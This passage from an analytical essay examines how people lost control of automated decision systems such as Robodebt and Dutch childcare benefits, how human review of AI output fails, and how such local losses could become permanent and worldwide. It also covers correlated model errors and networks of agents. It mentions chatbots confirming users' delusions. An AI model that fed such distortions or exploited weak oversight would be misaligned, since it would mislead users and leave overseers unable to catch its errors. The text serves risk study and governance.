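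From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model's factors included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) extended the earlier account of system-level bureaucracy to agencies that use data science to decide where to direct their attention. The model could put a family under suspicion, but the family's ruin came from the strict recovery rules, which would have stayed in place if human investigators had replaced the model.

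In 2017 the national ombudsman called for compensation for one group of parents, and a legal adviser inside the tax authority privately recommended the same, but the authority resisted. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept investigating, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

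In December 2020, the parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, but his party again won the most seats two months later, and he remained prime minister.

### The law changed and the software did not

Australia had another failure while the Robodebt inquiry was still under way. Since 2018, unemployed people there have received demerit points for missing tasks such as appointments with an employment adviser, and those who keep missing them can lose their benefit. Until April 2022, officials had to stop the payment if they found that such a person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that officials also had to consider whether stopping the payment was the right response, for instance when someone who missed a morning appointment had turned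 up that afternoon.

Nobody changed the computer system, so it still cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people had unlawfully lost their payments in this way before the employment department stopped the cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 people lost theirs automatically after that, under a related rule. A person took part in each of the 964 decisions but answered only the first of the two questions the law now required.

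The mistake began when the department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated system worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Parliament had also ordered the department to draw up rules to protect people who used its digital services, but more than three years later the department still had not done so. Deloitte, a consultancy, reviewed the system in June 2025 and could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

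InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the department had draft legal advice about the problem in March 2024 but kept cancelling payments for about four months. It still stopped much faster than happened with Robodebt, and before the Ombudsman began to investigate. But the department had taken almost two years to notice the problem.

### Why nobody switched them off

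In all four cases somebody had the authority to stop the system.

| Case | Who noticed | Who could act | What they gained by waiting | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | Government lawyers, recipients, welfare groups, the tribunal | Ministers and heads of departments | Expected savings, and no admission that the scheme was illegal | Two Federal Court cases |
| **MiDAS** | Claimants, their lawyers, journalists | The agency and the state government | Penalty income and a smaller payroll | Press coverage and public criticism |
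| **Dutch childcare benefits** | Parents, the ombudsman, a legal adviser | The tax authority, ministers, parliament | Recovered money and a reputation for being tough on fraud | Journalists and members of parliament, then a court |
| **Australian job seekers** | The department, after about two years | The head of the department | No interruption to the system | The department itself |

False debts could be worth collecting partly because a successful individual appeal cancels only one debt. The average Robodebt was about $2,200. If an agency raises 2,000 such debts and one person appeals and wins, it gives up $2,200 and can still demand about $4.4 million from the others, no matter how many of their debts are also false. Only a class action or a ruling against the method would make the error expensive.

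Some of these gains never materialised. The Australian government had expected a package of measures, mostly Robodebt, to save $1.7 billion over five years. The savings fell short even while the scheme was running, because the department had overestimated the debts and had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. The legal bills are still growing, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation. But most of these costs came years later and fell on taxpayers, while the officials who had promised the savings risked embarrassment as soon as they admitted the mistake.

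Money explains less about the job seekers. Each had to wait at least four weeks before getting benefits again. At the lowest rate in 2025, $715 a fortnight, withholding four weeks of benefits from all 964 people would have saved the government about $1.4 million, which is trivial in a national budget. Carelessness better explains the first two years, and reluctance to interrupt the system better explains the last four months.

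No agency that stopped using one of these systems found it indispensable. Britain may have come closer to being unable to do without one. Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, also runs on automated calculations, which can make payments swing wildly for people with irregular earnings. According to Carney, the government refused to change the system after rulings against it, and successfully argued that rebuilding it would cost too much.

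### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. One was a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to appeal, plain explanations, and algorithms that independent experts could inspect. Another was a body with the power to audit such systems.

Australia has repaired much of the oversight system that failed. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. It can publish important first-level rulings, and its president can report a recurring problem to ministers, the department concerned and a revived Administrative Review Council. Departments then have three months to tell the council what they have done about the problem. A 2025 law requires agency heads to help the Ombudsman with investigations. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies when they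 use computer programs to make decisions that significantly affect people, but they need not explain how the programs work.

In 2024 a panel of the old tribunal ruled that officials were assigning some people's income to the wrong fortnights, and the new tribunal's president soon referred this to the council as a systemic issue. The council decided not to hold an inquiry, but the department had already stopped recovering the affected debts. The tribunal did not discover the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments. It hears only the cases that people bring, and Carney doubts that many more people will appeal, because they still have to go through an internal review first.

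The government is still consulting on the legal framework that the Commission wanted. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed her own in the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would let people override automated decisions, but the government was unlikely to support it. Official guidance has become stricter in the meantime. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the government's bills, states in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a computer system may make an administrative decision under legislation only if the legislation expressly allows it.

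Carney tests the reforms by imagining a scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality. Judges stopped Robodebt because averaging broke the Social Security Act, and they could have done little about a formula that was lawful but wrong. He doubts such a scheme would have ended under the old rules without a change of government. The new tribunal could report the problem but could not make a department fix it. To make averaging lawful, though, ministers would have had to ask Parliament to change people's entitlements from years earlier. The Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and from the public, and officials avoided that debate by leaving averaging out of the proposal.

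## Does human review amount to control? Evidence from experiments

Michigan returned fraud decisions to trained investigators, but people had also taken part in the faulty decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits affair and Australia's unlawful payment cancellations. Experiments show more directly what people notice and what they let through when they check a machine's work.

### The ironies of automation

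Designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this affects operators of industrial plants, who have to watch the computer that controls the plant and take over if something goes wrong. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and automation removes the daily practice that used to prepare operators for it.

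An experienced operator can adjust a process smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time and usually needs to do something out of the ordinary.

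Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The problem gets worse as the system becomes more accurate. A reviewer who checks 100 decisions a day will see a mistake about once a day if the system gets one decision in 100 wrong. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, the reviewer will see a mistake about once every 100 working days, and may have stopped looking carefully long before then.

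Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She thought that only an automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds, and that people shouldn't build a plant if they couldn't provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same concern applies to Amazon's purchasing software.

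### Missing what the machine misses

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, causes two kinds of mistake. People overlook problems that the machine didn't report (omission errors), or they follow its wrong advice although better information is available (commission errors).

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on simulated flight tasks. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the session's 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six.

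Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. The experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The students even underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 81 per cent when the true figure was 94 per cent. Knowing that a system makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make people check it.

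The aid still improved the students' overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89. Those with it gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it on the 88 events it handled properly, but about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. An organisation that looked only at total accuracy would conclude that the aid was a success, and might not notice that people had become worse at catching its failures.

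### What training and accountability can repair

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction or telling students that they must check every instruction. Explaining automation bias to them reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to question, whereas nothing prompts them to look for an event the machine has missed.

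Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The bias is therefore not limited to students in a laboratory, who may care less than professionals about getting things right. Skitka's results suggest, however, that training can make some errors less common. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, so giving reviewers less to do may help more than telling them to be careful.

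The evidence on whether accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites other research in which accountability did reduce automation bias.

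The pilots also tended to remember warning signs that had never appeared. Reviewers who tell their agency that they checked a case may therefore be honest but mistaken.

### A judge who often disagreed

Some people overrule machines readily. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a program scores the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit another crime, and recommends whether to demand cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed an experiment in which the judge saw this recommendation in 948 randomly selected cases and decided another 943 without it.

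The judge's decisions matched the program's recommendations in about 70 per cent of cases when the judge did not see them, and in about 75 per cent when the judge did. When they disagreed, the program was usually harsher. The judge saw a recommendation of cash bail for 335 people and demanded no money from 162 of them. Showing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge's decisions were wrong. Following the program automatically would probably have been worse, mainly because more people who would have committed no crime if released without bail would have had to pay it.

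The judge had real power over these decisions, even though the program didn't make them more accurate. Other American courts seem similar. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, found that risk scores had at most modest effects on decisions about bail and sentencing. Judges often overruled the scores, but there was little evidence about when this improved their decisions. A judge may see signs of remorse that the program can't take into account, or may be swayed by tiredness or a defendant's manner.

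### Green's objection

A rule that requires human review can make matters worse if the review doesn't work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect of them. The policies still make faulty systems look safe, Green argued, so governments adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that built the system can blame the reviewer.

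Green therefore wants the agency to bear the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its reviewers could catch mistakes. The public could then examine and approve the plan. Robodebt might not have been approved under this process, since its designers avoided asking Parliament for a law. But the government was willing to mislead its own ombudsman, so its justification might have been misleading too.

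The best counterexample to Green's first point comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which Green acknowledges as an exception. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored each case from 1 to 20. If the program put a child at very high risk of removal from home, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the program some incorrect data, so it showed wrong scores in some cases.

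De-Arteaga and colleagues used this accident to find out whether staff had followed the wrong scores. They compared the score staff saw with the correct score in 11,802 cases. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. These extra investigations were often justified. Social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

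Staff were less successful when scores were too high. The program flagged some cases as needing a supervisor's approval to drop. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all these cases, and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. Many of the errors were small, and even the correct score was only a prediction. Still, staff clearly did more than approve what the program recommended.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the original records, where the data were correct, and had time to read them. They think it also helped that staff had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. That advantage may disappear as new employees replace these staff, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

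### Checking the work of language models

A language model can explain its answer and cite sources, which should make its mistakes easier to find. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered each question about skin diseases on their own, then saw a model's answer with its citations and could change theirs. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

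The citations helped when the model was right and did harm when it was wrong. When the model was wrong and physicians had already answered correctly, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought the citations didn't support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought the citations did. These numbers are small, and the questions on which a wrong answer looked well supported may have been harder. Still, a physician can read the sources, as a reviewer should, find that they seem to support the model, and end up with the wrong answer.

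Experts accept bad advice more often in some tasks than in others. In *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, an experiment in pathology, medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), they replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were larger.

Effort also affects whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. Having to justify each change may have discouraged Amazon's vendor managers in the same way.

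AI agents, which carry out whole tasks, give reviewers more to check and less direct knowledge of how the work was done. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed an automatic check, and sometimes it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. People readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects and remained highly confident. Some ran general tests that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

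The researchers planted these defects, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are in ordinary work, but it supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously". In earlier interviews by the same team, one AI user recalled becoming more careful only after a model cited an article that didn't exist. Another said their coding skills were "getting rusty".

Reviewers can start before the work is finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice (2026)*, an exploratory study of software developers, describes oversight that begins when they configure an agent and plan its task, and continues while they verify the results.

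### When people hand over their own decisions

Most people who use a chatbot at home have no employer telling them to accept its advice, but they might still give up their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this might be happening, using Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, and for signs that this had happened.

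| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements | The user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI | Lower, but above 0.01% | None detected |
| Actions | The user leaves many personal decisions to the AI | Lower, but above 0.01% | 0.018% |

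Some users repeatedly asked an AI what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send its words unchanged. Some of them later said they regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

Severe cases were rare, but if chatbots handled 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 such cases daily. The potential for moderate or severe distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health care, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

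These figures are rough. The classifier was within one level of a human rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but there were only four levels, so a disagreement of one level could turn a moderate case into a severe one. The researchers also couldn't see what most users did after a conversation ended. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may reflect a change in the models, in the users, or in who gave ratings.

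Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, so a company that trained its models to earn approval could encourage the behaviour by accident. User satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether users are still making their own decisions.

Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to gradual disempowerment. They expect teams of people and AI to compete with people working alone before AI competes by itself. If such teams win business but express their human members' values less faithfully, people could lose influence while still taking part in every decision. They don't test this idea, and the low rate in software development is some evidence against it for technical work.

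### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer controls a decision only if they have enough time to examine it, some information from outside the system, the skill to decide without the system, and the freedom to disagree without penalty. The Allegheny staff had the time, information and skill, and could overrule most scores without asking anyone. The physicians had skill and freedom, but the model chose the sources they saw. Amazon's vendor managers had the skill, but targets discouraged them from using it.

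To judge whether these conditions hold, comparing how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong is more useful than counting overrides. A reviewer who rejects a third of a system's recommendations at random has a high override rate but catches only a third of its mistakes. Where a physician and the model disagreed and one was correct, physicians switched to the model's answer in 64 per cent of cases when it was right and 35 per cent when it was wrong. An organisation can measure this with past cases whose correct outcome it knows. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to a working system, because operators would stop trusting it.

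Even a reviewer who meets all these conditions may control only individual decisions. The Allegheny staff saw a score without the data behind it, so they could reject a score that didn't fit a family's records but couldn't easily tell that the program was misreading those records. They made up for many of its errors, apparently without discovering the fault.

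## Could local losses of control become permanent and worldwide?

In nearly all the cases described so far, people eventually regained control. Anyone who thinks narrow systems could take control from humanity as a whole has to explain how such local losses might spread worldwide and leave nobody able to reverse them.

### How the local losses ended

| Case | Who lost control | For how long | Who restored it | Could people outside the system still act? |
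|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share crash of May 2010 | Traders and exchanges | Minutes | The Chicago exchange, through an automatic pause it had set in advance | Yes. Exchanges cancelled trades and regulators added safeguards |
| Knight Capital | The firm | About 45 minutes | The firm | Yes. The SEC penalised it afterwards |
| Southwest Airlines | The airline | About a week | Its staff, after it cancelled more than half its flights | Yes. The government secured refunds |
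| Amazon's purchasing software | Vendor managers | Since the mid-2010s | Nobody, on the published accounts | Yes. Executives could restore the override |
| MiDAS | Claimants | 22 months | The agency, under public pressure | Yes, but the courts took much longer |
| Australian job seekers | Claimants | About 27 months | The employment department | Yes, but the Ombudsman began investigating only later |
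| Robodebt | Welfare recipients | More than three years | The Federal Court | Yes, but the Ombudsman and the tribunal failed to end it |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents | About six years | Journalists, members of parliament and a court | Yes, but the same court had upheld the rule for years |

People regained control within minutes or days when the organisation running the system was itself losing money, but it took years when the people harmed had to persuade somebody else to act. In every case, though, there was a court, regulator, journalist or senior manager who did not depend on the faulty system.

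These cases are a biased sample. Investigators write about failures that somebody noticed, and people are more likely to notice a failure that somebody is trying to end. Pricing software that had overcharged customers for years without anyone finding out would be missing from the table. The cases are good evidence that people can recover from local losses of control, but not of how often they fail to recover.

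### What would make a loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki count human disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if people have lost both their influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of getting it back. This could happen even if people were healthy and rich. Heavy dependence on machines or a long interruption of control would not be enough alone. Even a failure to recover within a century would not prove that recovery was impossible. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment therefore has to explain what would prevent recovery.

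Four conditions would probably have to hold together:

- automated systems run nearly every essential activity, so people can't retreat to a part of the economy that they still control;
- the systems depend on one another, so repairing or replacing one of them achieves little;
- people have no fallback capacity and can't rebuild it in time;
- no court, regulator, journalist, voter or foreign government can still force a change.

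None of the cases in the table came close to meeting all four conditions. The Federal Court could stop Robodebt because its judges did not need Robodebt to decide cases. Humanity as a whole has no outside body to appeal to, so any correction would have to come from people whose own work did not depend on the failing systems.

People can usually relearn lost skills. The hospital staff who have forgotten how to build a rota could work it out again in a few days. Dependence becomes much more dangerous when essential supplies would run out before people could relearn the work. A city with two weeks of food can't wait two years for people to learn to distribute food without software. Even then, survivors elsewhere might rebuild, so a terrible disaster would not necessarily be permanent.

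The last condition is the hardest to meet without a strategic opponent, because a narrow system usually can't prevent people from stopping it. But other people can block attempts to stop it, as Australian officials did for years with Robodebt.

Such schemes end partly because their human defenders retire, lose elections or change their minds. A dictatorship with automated police and soldiers might last much longer. The public might then never regain control, but the rulers would still have it, so humanity as a whole would not have lost control to a machine. The official definitions would not count this as loss of control.

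Sienicki and Sienicki also separate permanent losses that follow a catastrophe from those that happen without one. They give no estimates, so the figures here are invented. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and one such catastrophe in five leads to a permanent loss, which makes a 2 per cent risk. If there is also a 3 per cent chance that people lose control permanently through gradual change alone, the total risk is 5 per cent, and an assessment that considered only catastrophes would miss more than half of it.

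### Ten failures or one cause

Suppose a society depends on ten sectors, such as electricity, food and finance, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being out of human control in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing control of all ten in the same year is 0.1 to the power of ten, or one in ten billion. Now suppose a shared cause, with a 5 per cent chance of occurring each year, would put all ten out of control together. The chance of losing control of all ten is then at least 5 per cent, which is 500 million times as high.

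For a fair comparison, suppose each sector in the second society still has a 10 per cent total chance of failure, half of it from the shared cause.

| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sectors out of control in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one sector is out of control | 65% | 45% |
| Chance that all ten are | 1 in 10 billion | About 5% |

The society with the shared cause would probably look safer to someone who watched both for a few years, because it would have more years without any failure. Yet if its engineers prevented every failure that begins within a single sector, it would still face a 5 per cent chance each year of losing all ten. The number of local failures is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a worldwide one, which depends more on whether the failures have causes in common.

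Failures can also spread from one sector to another. Communications need electricity, and the engineers who repair the power network need communications, so a failure in one can delay repairs to the other. Sienicki and Sienicki cite models in which networks are more vulnerable when they depend on each other. Spare equipment and alternative suppliers can stop a failure from spreading, but only if they don't depend on whatever has failed.

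In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats the 2010 share crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Firms took years to automate their trading, and then the market lost almost $1 trillion within minutes. The crash shows how slow change can lead to sudden failure, but it is a poor precedent for a permanent loss because prices soon recovered.

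The risk also accumulates over time. Stix and colleagues expect that society may eventually give advanced AI so much access and authority that a single malfunction could lead to loss of control. They think this "state of vulnerability" would be precarious even if researchers solved alignment, because ordinary malfunctions would still happen. If the chance of a serious malfunction were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 per cent. People might still recover from such a malfunction, so the cumulative risk is a reason to keep fallback capacity, but not evidence that a permanent loss of control is likely.

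### Shared models

Many organisations now build their products on a few companies' language models, so these models could be a shared cause of local losses of control. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, according to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*. If two models chose wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree only a third of the time. The largest and most accurate models were the most alike in their errors.

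Two models may make the same mistake because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and such answers might mislead two unrelated people as well. Whatever the cause, shared mistakes are a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. The Gradient Institute warns that a shared error can look like confirmation, and suggests treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar question as a possible warning sign.

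Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, worked out why adding more models may not help. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The variance of the remainder, averaged over *N* models, is

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for a single model and ρ is the average correlation between models. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second stays the same. In this experiment, σ² was about 0.021 and the second term about 0.010. Averaging seven models would reduce the variance to about 0.012, and averaging a million could not bring it below 0.010.

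More capable models behaved more alike. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different ones, so buying from several suppliers may give less protection than it seems to. This evidence is weak because it comes from only seven models.

Ross and colleagues then let models trade in a simulated market. With accurate information, the models brought the price closer to the asset's true value, and did so more effectively as their share of the trading grew. The researchers next gave every model the same false commentary, which said the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When models did all the trading, the average gap between price and true value rose to five to seven times the baseline. The researchers did not test whether human traders would also have believed eight unanimous comments. Because they introduced the shared error themselves, the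 experiment shows how much damage such an error could do, but not how often one would occur.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research in which equally accurate models made conflicting predictions about the same people, so organisations can often choose between different models without losing accuracy. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes 21 AI agents that use different methods to build investment portfolios. It says that if they all run on one language model, their apparent variety may conceal "a single hidden bet". It proposes using several models and combining them with conventional calculations that don't rely on a language model.

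People may still be able to see shared errors, overrule the model or stop using it, so these errors don't by themselves amount to a loss of control. They become more dangerous when reviewers use the same model to check the work, or when so many organisations depend on a model that its owner can't realistically withdraw it. A shared model also gives people a single place to intervene. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o for all its users by withdrawing one update, whereas a fault in a thousand separate programs might need a thousand repairs. This advantage disappears once a company has published the model's weights and other people run their own copies.

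### Social media and slow harm

Social media is often presented as a case where a fairly narrow technology, the ranking of posts, has already weakened society's control over its own affairs. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use it in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* to explain how AI might do harm that isn't visible in any single event. Each post in a feed may be acceptable while the feed as a whole keeps showing someone the same narrow range of views. People respond to what they see, and their responses influence what they see next. In one study cited in the paper, users who received approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later.

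The evidence on harm is mixed. Another study that Li and colleagues cite found that well-being rose with social media use for some adolescents, fell for others, and hardly changed for the rest. Such a correlation doesn't establish that social media affects well-being, because unhappiness may lead people to use social media more. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. They use the comparison with social media to decide what researchers should measure in AI, without assuming that AI has the same effects.

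Social media companies can change how they rank posts whenever they like. Because they have kept that control, social media is not a worldwide loss of control in the sense used here, even on the most pessimistic account. The public has much less control, since users can't see exactly why a post appeared and may lose touch with friends if they leave.

The case is more relevant to how outside correctors fail. Courts and regulators usually want evidence before they act, and a slow harm with many possible causes may remain in dispute for years, leaving them able to act but unsure whether they should. But the dispute in this case may have lasted because the average harm is small, and the evidence Li and colleagues describe doesn't settle which explanation is right.

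### Do many narrow systems make a general one?

Narrow systems that worked together well enough to run a society might no longer be narrow. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general intelligence might take the form of many AI services, with no single machine able to do everything. He defined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A collection of services has this ability if it can create new services.

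In Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, a collection of AI services develops new ones as needed. If someone needed software to design bridges and none existed, some services would propose and build it, others would criticise and test it, and the finished program would join the collection. In his slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler wrote that the word "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

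Drexler did not expect such a collection to behave like a single agent with a single goal. One service can propose a plan while another checks it for flaws, and a customer can consult either. A program that only translates can't coordinate a secret plan with other services. If he is right, AI could become general without becoming the strategic opponent that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. But he accepted that dangerous agent-like behaviour might emerge by accident, and that the same services would make it easier to build a dangerous agent on purpose.

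Drexler also doubted that competition would force people to hand over strategic decisions. Speed is decisive in missile defence and high-frequency trading, but a strategy takes months or years to carry out. A system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options. This is a good reply to Critch's story of boards that give up their influence because meetings slow the company down, but a less convincing argument that people would be in control. He said that a leader short of time could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice", but the experiments on human review suggest that such a leader would often miss a bad option.

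In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed the idea for AI agents that can pass work to one another. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, a second finds the news, a third extracts figures from company documents, and a fourth analyses them. None could write the report alone. With enough agents and skills, such a network might do anything people routinely do, which is how the researchers define AGI. They call this "patchwork AGI". It might emerge gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better way to divide the work, and people might not recognise it at first.

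*Superminds Test* (2026) counts a group as collectively intelligent only if it does better than its best member could alone. A million agents that never read one another's work would fail that test despite their number. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as an open question whether copies of a single model gain much by working together. According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), a society of specialist systems would need to cover enough domains, resolve conflicts between specialists, and pass structured information among them to have many of AGI's useful properties.

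The narrow systems in the earlier cases did none of this. Robodebt could not have used Southwest's scheduling program, and neither could have learned to trade shares. Connecting them would not have created a general intelligence, but it could have spread failures between them, because systems can fail together without being able to combine their abilities. A society could therefore lose control of all ten sectors at once, through a shared cause, without anything resembling AGI.

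Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI. People can record, slow down or stop exchanges between agents, whereas a single model's reasoning is hard to inspect. Their proposal depends on keeping the agents in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and essential infrastructure. They also accept that a capable network might produce more actions than human reviewers could check.

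A network that could run industry, research and security so well that people never regained control would come close to meeting Tomašev and colleagues' definition of AGI. Whether people had lost control before AGI would then depend partly on what we call the network. The question might have no clear answer even afterwards, because patchwork AGI may not arrive on a definite date. It is more than a matter of naming if a narrow system does irreversible damage, or if people use narrow systems to keep others from regaining control.

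## Should alignment and governance priorities change?

Whether a network of AI agents counts as AGI may make little difference to people who can no longer stop it, but such labels matter a great deal in law. Most new rules for advanced AI take effect at a capability threshold, defined by measured ability or by the computing power that usually produces it. A narrow system never reaches such a threshold, however many people depend on it. If people can lose control to systems that lack general intelligence, the rules may not cover some of those systems.

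### What triggers the present rules

The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models and high-risk uses separately. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those who ignore them since August 2026. Duties for high-risk uses such as welfare, hiring and credit were also due to start in August 2026, according to National Law Review, but have been delayed. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. For sixteen months, the Commission can therefore fine developers of general-purpose models, while an agency that uses AI to reclaim benefits has none of the Act's high-risk duties.

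Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. A recital in the Act states that thresholds should be "strong predictors of generality". The European Commission can also designate a model because of its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive. These criteria come close to measuring dependence, but access is a poor substitute for it, because ten thousand firms might use a model only to polish emails and a single water company might be unable to operate without one.

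California's Senate Bill 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Stix and colleagues note that the bill includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents these developers should identify, respond to and report. Companies' voluntary safety frameworks are also based on what a model can do. Google DeepMind, for example, has committed to testing its models for abilities that could help them undermine human control.

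### Which past failures the rules would have covered

None of the capability-based rules would have applied to the systems behind the historical losses of control. The EU's list of high-risk uses is more promising. The table treats each system as if it had operated in the EU after December 2027.

| System | Is it AI under the Act? | Is the use on the high-risk list? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Probably not, because people wrote the averaging rule | Yes, reclaiming benefits |
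| MiDAS | Unclear | Yes, reclaiming benefits |
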